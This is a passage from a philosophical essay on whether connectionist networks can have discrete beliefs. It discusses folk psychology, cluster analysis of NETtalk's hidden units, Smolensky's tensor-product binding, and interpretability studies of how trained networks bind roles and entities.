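He gives little weight to introspection. When he thinks spontaneously, he notices mostly loose associations of half-formed ideas, which would support connectionism if they supported anything. Orderly, sentence-like thoughts appear when he talks to himself, but these are outputs of his mental machinery and tell him little about how it works. He also rejects Martin Davies's claim that the ordinary concept of a thinker implies a particular architecture, because people count someone as a thinker for solving problems and pursuing goals.

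The remaining evidence is how people attribute beliefs, as in the example of Henry's nap. Bogdan points out that attributing a belief requires little. He can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whether the evidence is David's words or his face. People also draw distinctions when they attribute mental states that nobody expects to find in the head. They say that a woman saw the boat, or that she saw that the boat was approaching, without supposing that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts. Similarly, saying "she believes him" and "she believes that he is right" does not commit anyone to two kinds of inner state.

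Bogdan suggests that everyday psychology succeeds because it does not depend on a theory of the mind's underlying machinery. He starts from Fodor's claim that cognitive scientists know how to study specialised systems such as vision and grammar but not general thinking. Everyday explanations do well with general thinking. If they depended on a theory of the machinery, Bogdan argues, it would be a miracle that they succeed just where scientific theories of it fail.

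The boat and hot sand examples give good reason not to infer the structure of a mind from the sentences that describe it, but they bear less directly on Alice's case. Bogdan says that when he predicts that David will keep off the sand, he may be extrapolating from experience without tracing causes in David's mind. But Alice's two desires support the same prediction, that she will go to the office, and people can still ask which one made her go. Someone interested only in predicting today's trip would have no reason to ask. The answer might matter to other predictions, such as whether she will come in tomorrow when the assistant is away, and Bogdan's defenders could try to explain why people ask in that way.

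Andy Clark made a similar denial in *Associative Engines*, which Stich reviewed in 1994, and added conditions of his own. Clark borrowed Daniel Dennett's view that anything is a believer, whatever is inside it, if we can reliably and extensively predict its behavior by assuming that it is rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it on that basis. Stich agrees that if Dennett is right, the 1990 argument cannot get started. Clark also accepted a consequence that Dennett's critics had pressed as an objection, and denied that folk psychology must treat beliefs and desires as "straightforwardly causally potent". He separately proposed a counterfactual test for whether a belief was at work, which Stich answered in another paper.

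Dennett's view seems to count as believers some things that have no beliefs, such as a robot that looks up its responses in a table covering hundreds of millions of situations, or a humanlike organism that Martians control from far away. Egan can exclude the organism because its behavior lacks the right inner causes, but Clark had given up that requirement and needed others. One, which he called normative depth, is that a being grasps a concept only if it can judge that it once applied the concept wrongly. He also required that the being be capable of conscious experiences involving the concept.

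Stich offered his cat as a counterexample to Clark's view. He was not sure what it takes to judge that one has misapplied a concept, but he was pretty sure that his cat could not do it. Clark would therefore have to say that ordinary people think the cat has no beliefs, and Stich said that much of his family would disagree.

The normative depth requirement also has trouble excluding the robot, because the robot's table could contain an entry that makes it say "I was wrong to call that a dog". Whether the robot has then judged that it made a mistake, or has only produced the words, seems to depend on what happens inside it, which Dennett had hoped to leave out. The consciousness requirement may exclude the robot more successfully. But neither requirement calls for separate belief states, so if Clark is right about what people mean by belief, a conscious creature with a distributed memory could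 have beliefs.

### Evidence about what people assume

Stich called for empirical work on what ordinary people think, and compared folk psychology with folk physics, people's everyday expectations about how objects move. Experiments by Michael McCloskey and others had revealed surprising details of folk physics that nobody could have found by reflection, and Stich saw no reason why folk psychology should be easier to know. He was not convinced, though, that the existence of beliefs depends on what people assume about them.

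Egan cites attribution theorists, who study what people take to be the causes of behavior. They find that people explain an athlete's efforts partly by her belief that she is the best in her sport, or a man's lack of effort by his fear of failing. Egan also cites evidence from developmental psychologists that children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, but finds no sign that children at that age have any view about how beliefs are realised. Adults agree remarkably well about who believes what, although they have little idea what a belief is made of.

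These findings are evidence that people treat beliefs as causes, but they don't settle whether people treat beliefs as separate. Ramsey and colleagues say that ordinary explanations presuppose that one belief can be causally active while another is not. A six-year-old could make that presupposition without having a theory of cognitive architecture, and Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that six-year-olds have one.

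Even the claim that people see beliefs as inner causes is disputed. Curry (2018) argues in *Beliefs as inner causes* that many psychologists base this claim on an unsound argument by Donald Davidson. He thinks experimental work by Ian Apperly, Bertram Malle, Henry Wellman and Tania Lombrozo fits well with Gilbert Ryle's rival account, which treats a belief as a disposition rather than a hidden cause of behavior. Egan had rejected accounts like Ryle's, since the word "because" seems to function in the same way when we explain an action by a belief as when we explain a fire by an overloaded circuit.

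People may also talk about beliefs as separate because of how language works, rather than how they think of the mind. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, a response to a 2024 book by Krzysztof Posłajko, proposes that people understand one another holistically and nonverbally, and have to break this understanding into separate sentences to share it. The story of Henry's nap fits this proposal quite well, because anyone who reports what Henry forgot has to put it into a sentence. But people would talk the same way if they did think of beliefs as separate, so the story is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

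Common sense may vary between communities. *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* reviews anthropological work on practices in various cultures and languages that let people understand each other with hardly any reference to inner mental states. If the practices are as described, the first premise describes at most the common sense of some communities.

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether ordinary people take beliefs to be functionally discrete. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports evidence on a related question, how many kinds of belief people recognise. But people could recognise several kinds without thinking that beliefs of any kind can act one at a time.

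A direct test would need at least two questions. Participants could read about Alice and say whether there is a fact about which desire took her to the office. They could then learn that scientists had found no separate state in her for either desire, and say whether she still had both. If most participants said that there was a fact and that she still had both desires, that would favor Egan, because they would be treating the desires as able to act separately without requiring separate underlying states. If they decided that Alice had no such desires, the result would support the form of the premise that the 1990 argument needs.

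Bogdan would probably dismiss the result, because a questionnaire might record only people's opinions about the mind. He regards commonsense psychology as a universal and possibly innate skill, and he thinks these opinions are often silly and play no part in exercising it. But if the skill is what matters, eliminativists have a different problem. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that on some readings of "folk psychology" it does not consist of claims. In that case, it cannot include the false claim that beliefs are separate.

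## Clusters of hidden-unit activity as higher-level states

Someone who accepts that common sense requires separate belief states can still argue that connectionist networks have them. Ramsey and colleagues looked for such states among Network A's individual units, weights and biases. Andy Clark thought this was the wrong level. Networks that differ in every weight may still share something that shows up only in the patterns of activity across a whole hidden layer.

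In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argued that a good higher-level description can group mechanisms that are physically very different. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share almost no parts, but anyone who knows that both are clocks knows roughly what to expect of them. Clark held that the terms of folk psychology may group people in a similar way, even if they don't pick out discrete states of anyone's processing.

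To answer the 1990 argument on its own terms, Clark had to give such a description for neural networks, rather than just say that one might exist. Connectionist researchers already had a technique that seemed to provide one.

### How cluster analysis works

Cluster analysis starts with a network that has finished training. The researcher presents many inputs, leaves the weights alone, and records the hidden layer's activation pattern for each input. We can treat the values of four hidden units as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. The distance between two patterns p and q is then the ordinary straight-line distance:

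d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²]

The four patterns in this table are invented for illustration.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

P and Q differ by 0.1 on every unit, so the distance between them is √0.04, or 0.20. R and S are 0.39 apart. The other four distances are between 1.31 and 1.37.

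The analyst merges the nearest two patterns, P and Q, into a group, and then must choose how to measure distances from that group. One common rule, complete linkage, uses the distance between the farthest members. By that rule, R is 1.37 from the group and S is 1.34. R and S are only 0.39 apart, so they merge next. The last merger joins the two pairs at 1.37.

A tree records these mergers. P and Q join near the bottom, R and S a little higher, and the two branches meet only at the top. The long gap between 0.39 and 1.37 is the evidence that the patterns fall into two groups. The tree alone would not show this, because the procedure produces one from any set of points, even randomly scattered ones.

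Suppose a second network has the same patterns with the units shuffled, so that its unit 1 behaves like the first network's unit 3, and so on. Shuffling the units changes none of the distances between patterns, so the two trees are identical, even though a researcher who compared the networks unit by unit would find them quite different.

### The groupings in NETtalk

The best-known example is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to turn letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). Its input is seven letters at a time, and its output is the phoneme for the middle one, with the three letters on either side serving as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units feed 80 hidden units, which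 feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stand mostly for features of pronunciation, such as where in the mouth the speaker makes the sound, rather than for whole phonemes. The other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 weights, counting a threshold for every unit.

The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3, and back-propagation adjusted them after every word. The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had trained on 1,000 of the most common English words and gave the right phoneme 95% of the time. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on those words. It also generalized beyond them, scoring 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training.

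For any given input, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. To look for order in the layer as a whole, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden patterns for each of the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as "c" pronounced as "k". They then clustered the averages by complete linkage. Vowels and consonants separated completely at the top of the resulting tree. Further down, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

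Sejnowski and Rosenberg did the same with three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that had the same function. But the three trees were the same apart from some details. They concluded that one should look to groups of units, rather than single units or connections, for what such networks have in common.

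The networks' training targets make the agreement about vowels less surprising. In the published codes, nearly every vowel turns on an output unit for vowel height, and nearly every consonant leaves all of those units off. The targets for the stress units also differ between vowels and other letters. The output units get information about the text only from the hidden units, so any network that learned the task had to make the difference between vowels and consonants available in its hidden layer. The lower branches are harder to explain in this way, because nothing in the targets required the networks to group vowels by letter.

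Other networks developed groupings that their training targets did not mark. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, cites a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a text. Its inputs were arbitrary codes for words, but its hidden patterns separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered what analyses like Elman's imply, given Finch and Chater's work on similar linguistic categories. An analyst could check whether the same groupings appear without a network, by clustering words according to the words that occur next to them. If so, we might learn more from the groupings about English than about how the network works, although the network would still have had to pick up the pattern.

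### Clark's conclusion and Stich and Warfield's reply

In *Connectionist Minds* (1990), Clark used cluster analysis against the 1990 argument. Ladbury (2000) reports in *The Idea of a Cognitive Science* that Clark thought the argument seems plausible only because it describes networks at the level of units and weights. For certain types of network, a statistical analysis after training yields "cluster profiles" of their activity. Clark claimed that these profiles have meanings we can state, and that they distinguish the activity that causes the network's output from the rest. If he is right, the networks satisfy propositional modularity, because the profiles are interpretable and causally discrete, and psychologists could use them in lawlike generalisations.

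Stephen Stich and Ted Warfield replied in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* (1995). Ladbury reports two main objections. One is that Clark overgeneralises, since only a restricted class of networks has the cluster profiles. The other is that he risks making belief a matter of behavior, which would be unwelcome to anyone who wants to explain thinking by computations in the nervous system.

The objections are harder to answer together than separately. Clark could answer the first by saying that a network without neat clusters also has beliefs, provided it behaves like a believer. But then the clusters would no longer be what makes something a believer, and the second objection would apply.

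Shea, who argues that clusters carry meaning in networks, agrees that not every network has them. He treats how many do as an empirical question, and notes that some researchers design training to encourage clustering. This limits Clark's reply but doesn't defeat it. The 1990 argument is also about a restricted class of networks. If some networks with distributed storage have suitable clusters and others don't, whether connectionism threatens belief depends on which kind people resemble.

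### Inputs and stored propositions

NETtalk's clusters are groups of letters in context. They classify the network's current input, and none of them corresponds to a stored proposition. If NETtalk has stored anything that we could put into a sentence, it is something like "'c' is usually soft before 'e'", which governs how the network turns letters into hidden patterns but is not itself one of those patterns.

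Shea has a partial answer. On his theory, a cluster represents the relevant property that its inputs share and that distinguishes them from inputs in other clusters. The vowel cluster would mean roughly "this is a vowel", which is a complete thought that can be true or false. It would be false if a new input landed in the cluster without being a vowel. This helps answer a question Stich put to Clark in 1994, about how a network could ever misrepresent a pattern it had learned to recognise. Stich also asked at what point in training a gradually changing activation pattern begins to represent anything. Shea does not have to find that point, because he identifies clusters only once training is complete.

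"This is a vowel" is about whatever is presented to the network, unlike the belief that dogs have fur. Shea calls what his networks do "feature-placing" and says his theory does not extend to conceptual thought. The theory also explains what the hidden layer means only once the people who trained the network have settled what its outputs mean.

A cluster analysis of Network A's hidden patterns would not identify the belief that dogs have fur, although the network might look like a better case for Clark because its inputs are sentences. The analysis would group sentences that produce similar patterns, and might well put many of the true ones together, but a cluster of true sentences is not the belief that dogs have fur. The best candidate for that belief is the single pattern the network produces for "Dogs have fur", which is one point among sixteen and disappears when the next sentence arrives.

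In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark came to doubt that clusters in a single network could serve as beliefs. He considered Paul Churchland's suggestion that a good network might devote a region of its activation space to a situation such as a mouse eating sesame seeds. A creature with such a region, and with behavior as complex as ours, would surely count as having the corresponding belief. But Clark thought it unrealistic to expect regions in a single network to have such familiar contents. He pointed to patients with damage to small areas of the brain, who lose oddly specific abilities that everyday psychology would not have separated from others. He now suggested that beliefs may be properties of a whole creature with many networks, each handling some unfamiliar fragment of the task. This protects belief from the 1990 argument by giving up the search for a separate inner state, so it does not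 challenge the second premise.

### Causes or summaries

Nothing in the network measures distances or draws trees, so someone might say that clusters are only an analyst's summary of what the individual units do.

Shea replies that closeness matters causally, because when two patterns are close, the next layer receives similar values and so tends to respond to them alike. But closeness guarantees a similar response only when the outgoing weights are modest. Suppose an output unit has no bias and weights of 0, 0, 20 and −20 from the four units in the invented example. Its sums for P, Q, R and S are −2, 2, 4 and −6, and its outputs are about 0.12, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.00. These outputs group Q with R and P with S, although the tree pairs P with Q and R with S. Nearly all of NETtalk's weights were below 2 in size, and with four weights that small the sums for P and Q could differ by at most 0.8.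 But NETtalk has eighty hidden units, and small differences across them can add up.

NETtalk must pronounce the "e" in "bet" differently from the "i" in "bit", so differences within the vowel cluster must affect its output. Both letters belong to that cluster, so membership in it cannot explain why the network produces one vowel rather than the other. Shea allows for smaller clusters within larger ones, and the vowel cluster may still explain why the network produces a vowel rather than a consonant. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that a well-trained network seldom confused the two, and that early in training it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant.

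Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because it groups average patterns. The average pattern for a letter-to-sound correspondence may never occur, and two averages can be far apart even when the individual patterns overlap. A better test would be to move the hidden pattern for a vowel into the consonant region and see whether the network then produces a consonant. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did damage their network by adding random amounts to all the weights. This shows that the network tolerates damage, but not that its clusters affect its output.

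Even a successful intervention would establish less than Clark needs, because it would show only that a state meaning "this is a vowel" affects what the network does. Individual efficacy concerns stored beliefs, and the vowel cluster is not a stored belief.

### What separately trained networks have in common

Ramsey and colleagues claimed that networks storing the same information share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. The NETtalk trees count against this as a general claim about networks trained on the same material. Connectionist theory can describe distances between activation patterns, and since three networks separated vowels from consonants, we should expect a fourth trained the same way to do so too.

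Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell made a more systematic comparison in 2000, which Shea describes in detail. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks had one to ten hidden units and used four ways of coding the samples, with 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units. For each trained network, Laakso and Cottrell measured the distance between the hidden-unit patterns for each pair of samples and ranked the pairs from nearest to farthest. They compared the rankings from different networks on a scale from −1, for opposite orders, to +1, for identical ones. Because the method uses only the order of the distances, it can compare a network with three hidden units to one with ten.

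The scores were high for all the trained networks except those with only one or two hidden units. Comparing the input layers in the same way did not give high scores, so the similarity did not simply come from how the samples were coded. The networks all had the same five targets, however, and Shea thinks their hidden layers were probably just approximating the output categories. He also cites work by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task ended up with quite different arrangements. This kind of similarity therefore can't be assumed, though it is common enough to be worth explaining.

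The similarity that Laakso and Cottrell measured is also the wrong kind to vindicate the predicate "believes that dogs have fur". They compared networks that had learned to give the same answers to the same samples, whereas people who believe that dogs have fur disagree about much else. If Networks A and B arranged their sixteen shared sentences alike, that similarity would involve all sixteen, and we still would not know what either network has in common with one that agrees with them only that dogs have fur.

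To find that out, a researcher would have to train many networks on different sets of sentences, with "Dogs have fur" true in half the sets and false in the rest, and look for a feature of the hidden-unit patterns that separates the two groups of networks. The feature would also have to be more than the pattern that makes the output unit signal "true", because Ramsey and colleagues never denied that the networks have outputs in common.

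## Tensor products and the claim that belief is a lawlike category

Paul Smolensky thought connectionists could say what networks with the same belief have in common. He argued for this in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief*, published in 1995 in the same volume as Stich and Warfield's reply to him and Clark. He locates beliefs in patterns of activity across many units and does not require each belief to have units or weights of its own. His earlier work on tensor products helps explain this, because it describes exactly how a pattern can have meaningful parts even though every unit contributes to all of them.

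### Binding words to roles

A network that represents "dogs chase cats" must represent which animal chases which, since "cats chase dogs" combines the same three concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out that people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. They called this the systematicity of thought, and argued that connectionists could not explain it unless their networks ran a system of inner symbols. Smolensky (1990) says in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that his work on tensor products began as a response to them.

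The method treats a structure as a set of roles with something filling each one. The verb is the same in both sentences, so two roles are enough here, the chaser and the chased. Every filler and every role is a vector, meaning a list of activation values. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply each number in f by each number in r. The resulting grid of products is the outer product of the two vectors, written f ⊗ r, and each product is the activation of one unit. To represent the whole structure, we add the grids together:

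S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

Suppose the vector for dogs is (1, 2) and the vector for cats is (3, 1). The vector for the chaser role is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for the chased role is (0.8, −0.6). Binding a filler (dogs or cats) to a role then takes four units, one for each pair of a number from the filler's vector and a number from the role's vector.

| | Filler 1 × role 1 | Filler 1 × role 2 | Filler 2 × role 1 | Filler 2 × role 2 |
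|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs ⊗ chaser | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| cats ⊗ chased | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sum: "dogs chase cats" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The same procedure gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) for "cats chase dogs", so the network can tell the two sentences apart.

To find out who is chasing, we multiply the sum by the chaser role. The first two units give 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1, and the last two give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for dogs. Multiplying by the chased role in the same way gives (3, 1), the vector for cats.

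This works because the two role vectors are orthonormal. Each has length 1, and their inner product, which we get by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. When we multiply the sum by one role, the filler of that role comes back unchanged and the other filler disappears:

S · rᵢ = f₁(r₁ · rᵢ) + f₂(r₂ · rᵢ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · rᵢ) = fᵢ

All four units help to represent both dogs and cats, so silencing any one would distort both fillers. Smolensky shows that more familiar arrangements are special cases of the same method. One example is NETtalk's input layer, which has a separate unit for every combination of a letter and a position. He also points out that if each unit's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, a network with separate units for each binding can behave exactly like a fully distributed one. The two would still differ in how local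 damage affects them and in what they can easily learn. The equivalence supports Egan's claim that a representation can have effects without having its own part of the network. But it fails if the network has nonlinear units, as nearly all the networks in this debate do.

### When roles overlap

Suppose we change the chased role to (1, 0) and keep everything else the same. Both roles still have length 1, but their inner product is now 0.6. The four units for "dogs chase cats" take the values 3.6, 0.8, 2.2 and 1.6. Multiplying by the chaser role gives (2.8, 2.6), which is the vector for dogs plus 0.6 times the vector for cats. This is 1.61 from the vector for cats and 1.90 from the vector for dogs, so a decoder that chose the nearest known filler would identify cats as the chasers.

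Smolensky proves that, in general, the wrong filler comes in with a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between the two roles, multiplied by the length of the wrong role and divided by the length of the right one. We can avoid the error here by multiplying by (0, 1.25) instead of the chaser role. This gives (1, 2) again, because (0, 1.25) has an inner product of 1 with the chaser role and 0 with the chased role. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a third role for the verb would require longer vectors.

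When a network holds several sentences at once, a problem arises that no choice of role vectors solves. Adding the patterns for "dogs chase cats" and "foxes chase hens" gives exactly the same result as adding the patterns for "dogs chase hens" and "foxes chase cats". From the sum we can tell that dogs and foxes chase and that cats and hens are chased, but not who chases whom. Smolensky discusses this confusion using pairs of letters, and notes that more specific roles can remove it. For example, dogs could fill the role "chaser of cats" and foxes the role "chaser of hens". So we may be able to recover the parts of each proposition from a network but not the propositions themselves, which a defender of belief needs.

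### Belief as a disposition to produce a pattern

In *Realismo intencional, eliminativismo y psicología científica*, Skidelsky (2003) reports Smolensky's view that folk psychology is only slightly wrong if certain connectionist hypotheses are true. On this view, to say that a network believes something is to say that it is disposed to produce certain activation patterns, which encode the belief and have its meaning. The belief has no separate physical location, because it corresponds to a region in the space of the network's possible states. But the region can be identified abstractly, and Smolensky takes this to be enough for functional discreteness.

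In Smolensky's definition, the patterns are activations, but the disposition to produce them depends on the weights and so outlasts any one input. This makes the disposition a better candidate for standing belief than Clark's clusters, although Ramsey and colleagues had already considered and rejected such dispositions.

Smolensky holds that "believes that dogs have fur" is projectable because meaning belongs to the patterns. Psychologists could then generalise about all the systems that have this belief, however much their weights differ. But a predicate can have a clear meaning without being projectable, as "is a coin in my pocket" does. For the belief predicate to be projectable, networks disposed to produce the right pattern for "Dogs have fur" would also have to be alike in other ways, such as drawing similar inferences from it or being similarly likely to forget it.

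According to Skidelsky, Smolensky says that the individual units and weights are the causes, because the network's algorithm operates on them. A description of what a system computes need not match, part for part, a description of how it computes it. He therefore keeps two of the three elements of propositional modularity but gives up the third, the claim that beliefs are causes. His account does not let us say that Alice went to the office because of one desire and not the other, so it is hard to accept that folk psychology is only slightly wrong.

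Skidelsky accepts that the contents of beliefs have no causal role in connectionist models, but argues that the same is true of symbolic ones. A computer responds to the form of a symbol, not its meaning. In an example she takes from Robert Cummins, pressing the buttons on an adding machine causes the display to change, and the machine would work the same way whatever anyone took the buttons to mean. But we can explain why it counts as adding only if we interpret its states as numbers. Contents might explain a person's abilities in a similar way without causing anything.

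This is a good reply to someone who thinks that symbolic models make meaning itself a cause, but the two kinds of model still differ. In a symbolic model, we can ask whether the program used the symbol that means "dogs have fur" or another one. We can't ask this about the network because, on Smolensky's account, it has no separate part that carries that meaning.

### An illustration with no hidden units

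A simple example, which is not Smolensky's, shows what it could mean for networks with different weights to share a belief. Take Network A's 16 input units and connect them directly to the output unit, with no hidden units between them. Count the network as judging a sentence true if its output is above 0.5, which happens when the sum reaching the output unit is positive. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight of the inputs, so the network judges it true exactly when

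w₁ + w₂ + w₇ + w₈ + w₁₃ + w₁₄ + w₁₅ + w₁₆ + b > 0

This network has 17 adjustable numbers (16 weights and a bias), so we can think of each possible setting as a point in a 17-dimensional space. The inequality divides that space in two with a flat boundary. The settings at which the network classifies "Dogs have fur" as true form the half-space on one side. The average of any two of these settings is also in that half-space, so the network classifies the sentence as true there too.

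In this simple case, a single arithmetic condition on the weights identifies all the networks that classify the proposition as true, whatever else they have learned. We therefore do not need the list of individual networks that Ramsey and colleagues thought unavoidable.

However, no network of this kind could learn what Network A learned. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true in its training set, while "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false. The codes for the two true sentences add up to the same total as the codes for the two false ones. Without hidden units, the network's sums for the two pairs must therefore also have equal totals, but the true pair needs a positive total and the false pair a negative one. Ramsey and colleagues needed hidden units to teach a network all sixteen sentences.

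Once a network has hidden units, the weights and biases that make it classify a sentence as true generally no longer form a half-space. If we swap two of Network A's hidden units, along with all their weights and biases, the new network gives the same outputs as the original. But if we average the weights of the two networks, both hidden units end up with the same incoming weights, and the averaged network may give different outputs. We can still define the set of networks whose output for "Dogs have fur" is above 0.5, but to find out whether a network belongs to it, we generally have to compute its output for that sentence.

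Even in the simpler case, someone could object that the inequality only restates the behavior. The inequality holds when the weights add up to a positive number, which is just how the network arrives at "true". Folk psychology is more informative. For example, if Mary believes that dogs have fur and learns that Rex is a dog, we expect her to believe that Rex has fur.

Knowing that a network is in the half-space does help predict how it classifies other sentences. Suppose we draw the weights and the bias at random from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, and keep only the networks that classify "Dogs have fur" as true. The chance that one of them also classifies another sentence as true is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two input vectors, counting the bias as an extra input of 1. For "Cats have fur", the angle is about 39°, so the chance is about 78%, compared with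 50% among all the networks drawn.

So the predicate has some predictive value beyond the sentence that defines it. But the same formula gives about 72% for "Dogs have scales", because its code also overlaps with the code for "Dogs have fur". These predictions depend on how the modeller coded the sentences, not on what the sentences imply. Training would change the probabilities and might make them more sensible. To support Smolensky's claim that belief is projectable, someone would have to show that networks disposed to produce the pattern for the same proposition tend to make the inferences we would expect from that belief, even when they were trained in different ways.

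### Stich and Warfield's answer

Stich and Warfield answered Smolensky by splitting the 1990 conclusion into two claims. The first is that if the connectionist hypotheses are true, folk psychology is seriously mistaken. The second is that if folk psychology is seriously mistaken, there are no beliefs. They took Smolensky to accept the first and reject the second. Skidelsky thinks Smolensky rejected both, since he held that folk psychology would be only slightly mistaken.

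Stich and Warfield no longer thought that the failure of folk psychology would show that beliefs don't exist. They argued that even if nothing in a network had any of the features of propositional modularity, an eliminativist would need a further premise about how the word "belief" gets its reference or which features a belief must have. They considered the available premises very problematic.

This answer supports Smolensky's conclusion that beliefs may survive the success of connectionism, but it does not need his predicate to reach it. It also leaves open whether psychologists would have any use for the category of belief, since there could be beliefs even if no interesting laws applied to everyone who believed that dogs have fur.

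### Whether the parts of a tensor product are causes

Fodor agreed that thoughts have parts that affect what people think next, but denied that Smolensky's tensor products provide them. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, start with how parts work in a written sentence. Anyone who writes "dogs chase cats" also writes "dogs", so the word is on the page and can affect whatever reads the sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin hold that a symbolic theory can explain systematicity because inner symbols have parts in this sense, and those parts can be causes.

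In the example above, the four units have the values 3, −1, 2 and 1. None of these is the value that dogs ⊗ chaser alone would give that unit. The network is in one state, the sum, and Fodor and McLaughlin argue that what does not occur cannot cause anything. The sum of the two bindings is also the sum of many other pairs. For example, it equals (3, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) plus (−1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), and neither of the fillers in that pair, (3, 2) and (−1, 1), stands for anything.

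They also argue that it is not enough for a network to be capable of systematicity. Hadley (1997), in *Cognition, Systematicity and Nomic Necessity*, says this argument rests on a general principle of nomological necessity, or necessity according to natural law. Someone could build a network that represents "dogs chase cats" but cannot represent "cats chase dogs". An adequate theory should explain why minds like that do not occur, and showing that a network can represent both sentences does not explain this. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would pass if this requirement were right.

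Smolensky replied in *Constituent Structure and Explanation in an Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic Cognitive Architecture*, in the 1995 volume. He granted that the units and weights do the causal work, but held that the symbolic parts still help to explain the network's behaviour. As he later described the architecture in *Harmony in Linguistic Cognition* (2006), its units work in parallel like any connectionist network's, but they are specially organised so that we can describe the whole as a kind of symbolic system. On this view, the symbolic description explains which function the network computes, and the description of the units explains how.

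In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) took Smolensky to be proposing vectors that encode the tree structures of symbolic theories, and he objected to explaining thought by the structure of trees that have no effects. In *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity?*, Matthews (1997) thought that Smolensky's 1995 explanation escaped the recent objections but failed anyway, and that the symbolic explanation was little more than a promise of an explanation.

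The fact that many decompositions are possible is less damaging to Smolensky than it looks, because the rest of the network may respond to one of them in particular. Suppose the next layer multiplies the four values by the chaser role, as we did by hand. If we replace dogs with foxes in the sum, that layer's output changes from dogs to foxes, but if we replace cats with hens, the output stays the same. In that network, there is a good sense in which the filler of the chaser role makes a difference and the filler of the chased role does not. Whether this is enough to make the filler a cause is a philosophical question, but we can test whether a trained network responds to its states in this way.

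### Tests on trained networks

Smolensky designed his representations by hand, which left open whether networks would learn similar ones. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky (2019) investigated this in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and build a vector for the whole. For each network, they chose a set of roles, such as positions in the sequence, and trained a second model to approximate the network's vectors with sums of fillers bound to roles. They could then give the approximations to the original network's decoder to see whether it still produced the right output.

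The approximations worked very well for networks trained to reproduce short sequences of digits. They were less informative about four models trained on natural sentences, because a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order, approximated those models' vectors almost as well. A bag of words represents "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" identically. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the usual training tasks might not be enough to make networks develop robust structural representations.

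A good approximation does not prove that a network uses the structure, which was Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint. Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky (2020) addressed this in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They studied a recurrent network that had learned to translate simple commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, using a method that discovers the roles instead of requiring the researcher to supply them. When they subtracted the binding for one word from the network's internal vector and added the binding for another, the output changed as their analysis predicted. So the parts of the sum separately affected this network's behavior, even though they had no units of their own.

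Transformers, the networks behind current language models, may use a different method. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts stating facts about several people, such as which country each one lived in. The models marked each person and the matching country with related vectors, which work like shared labels. When the researchers swapped these vectors, the models matched people with the wrong countries. The pattern appeared in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested.

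This is also a way of binding, and the interventions are evidence that it affects the models' outputs. But the models seem to add a label to each item's vector instead of multiplying a filler by a role, and the person and the country stay at separate positions in the text. The experiment also concerned facts in the models' input, so it does not show whether facts learned in training, which a model has to store in its weights, have parts that can have separate effects.

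## Networks built so that single propositions can be removed

Ramsey and colleagues said that in a network like theirs it was "impossible to isolate some propositions as causally active" and others as inactive, not just that separate beliefs would be hard to find. A critic can answer this claim of impossibility by building a network with distributed storage and isolating one proposition in it.

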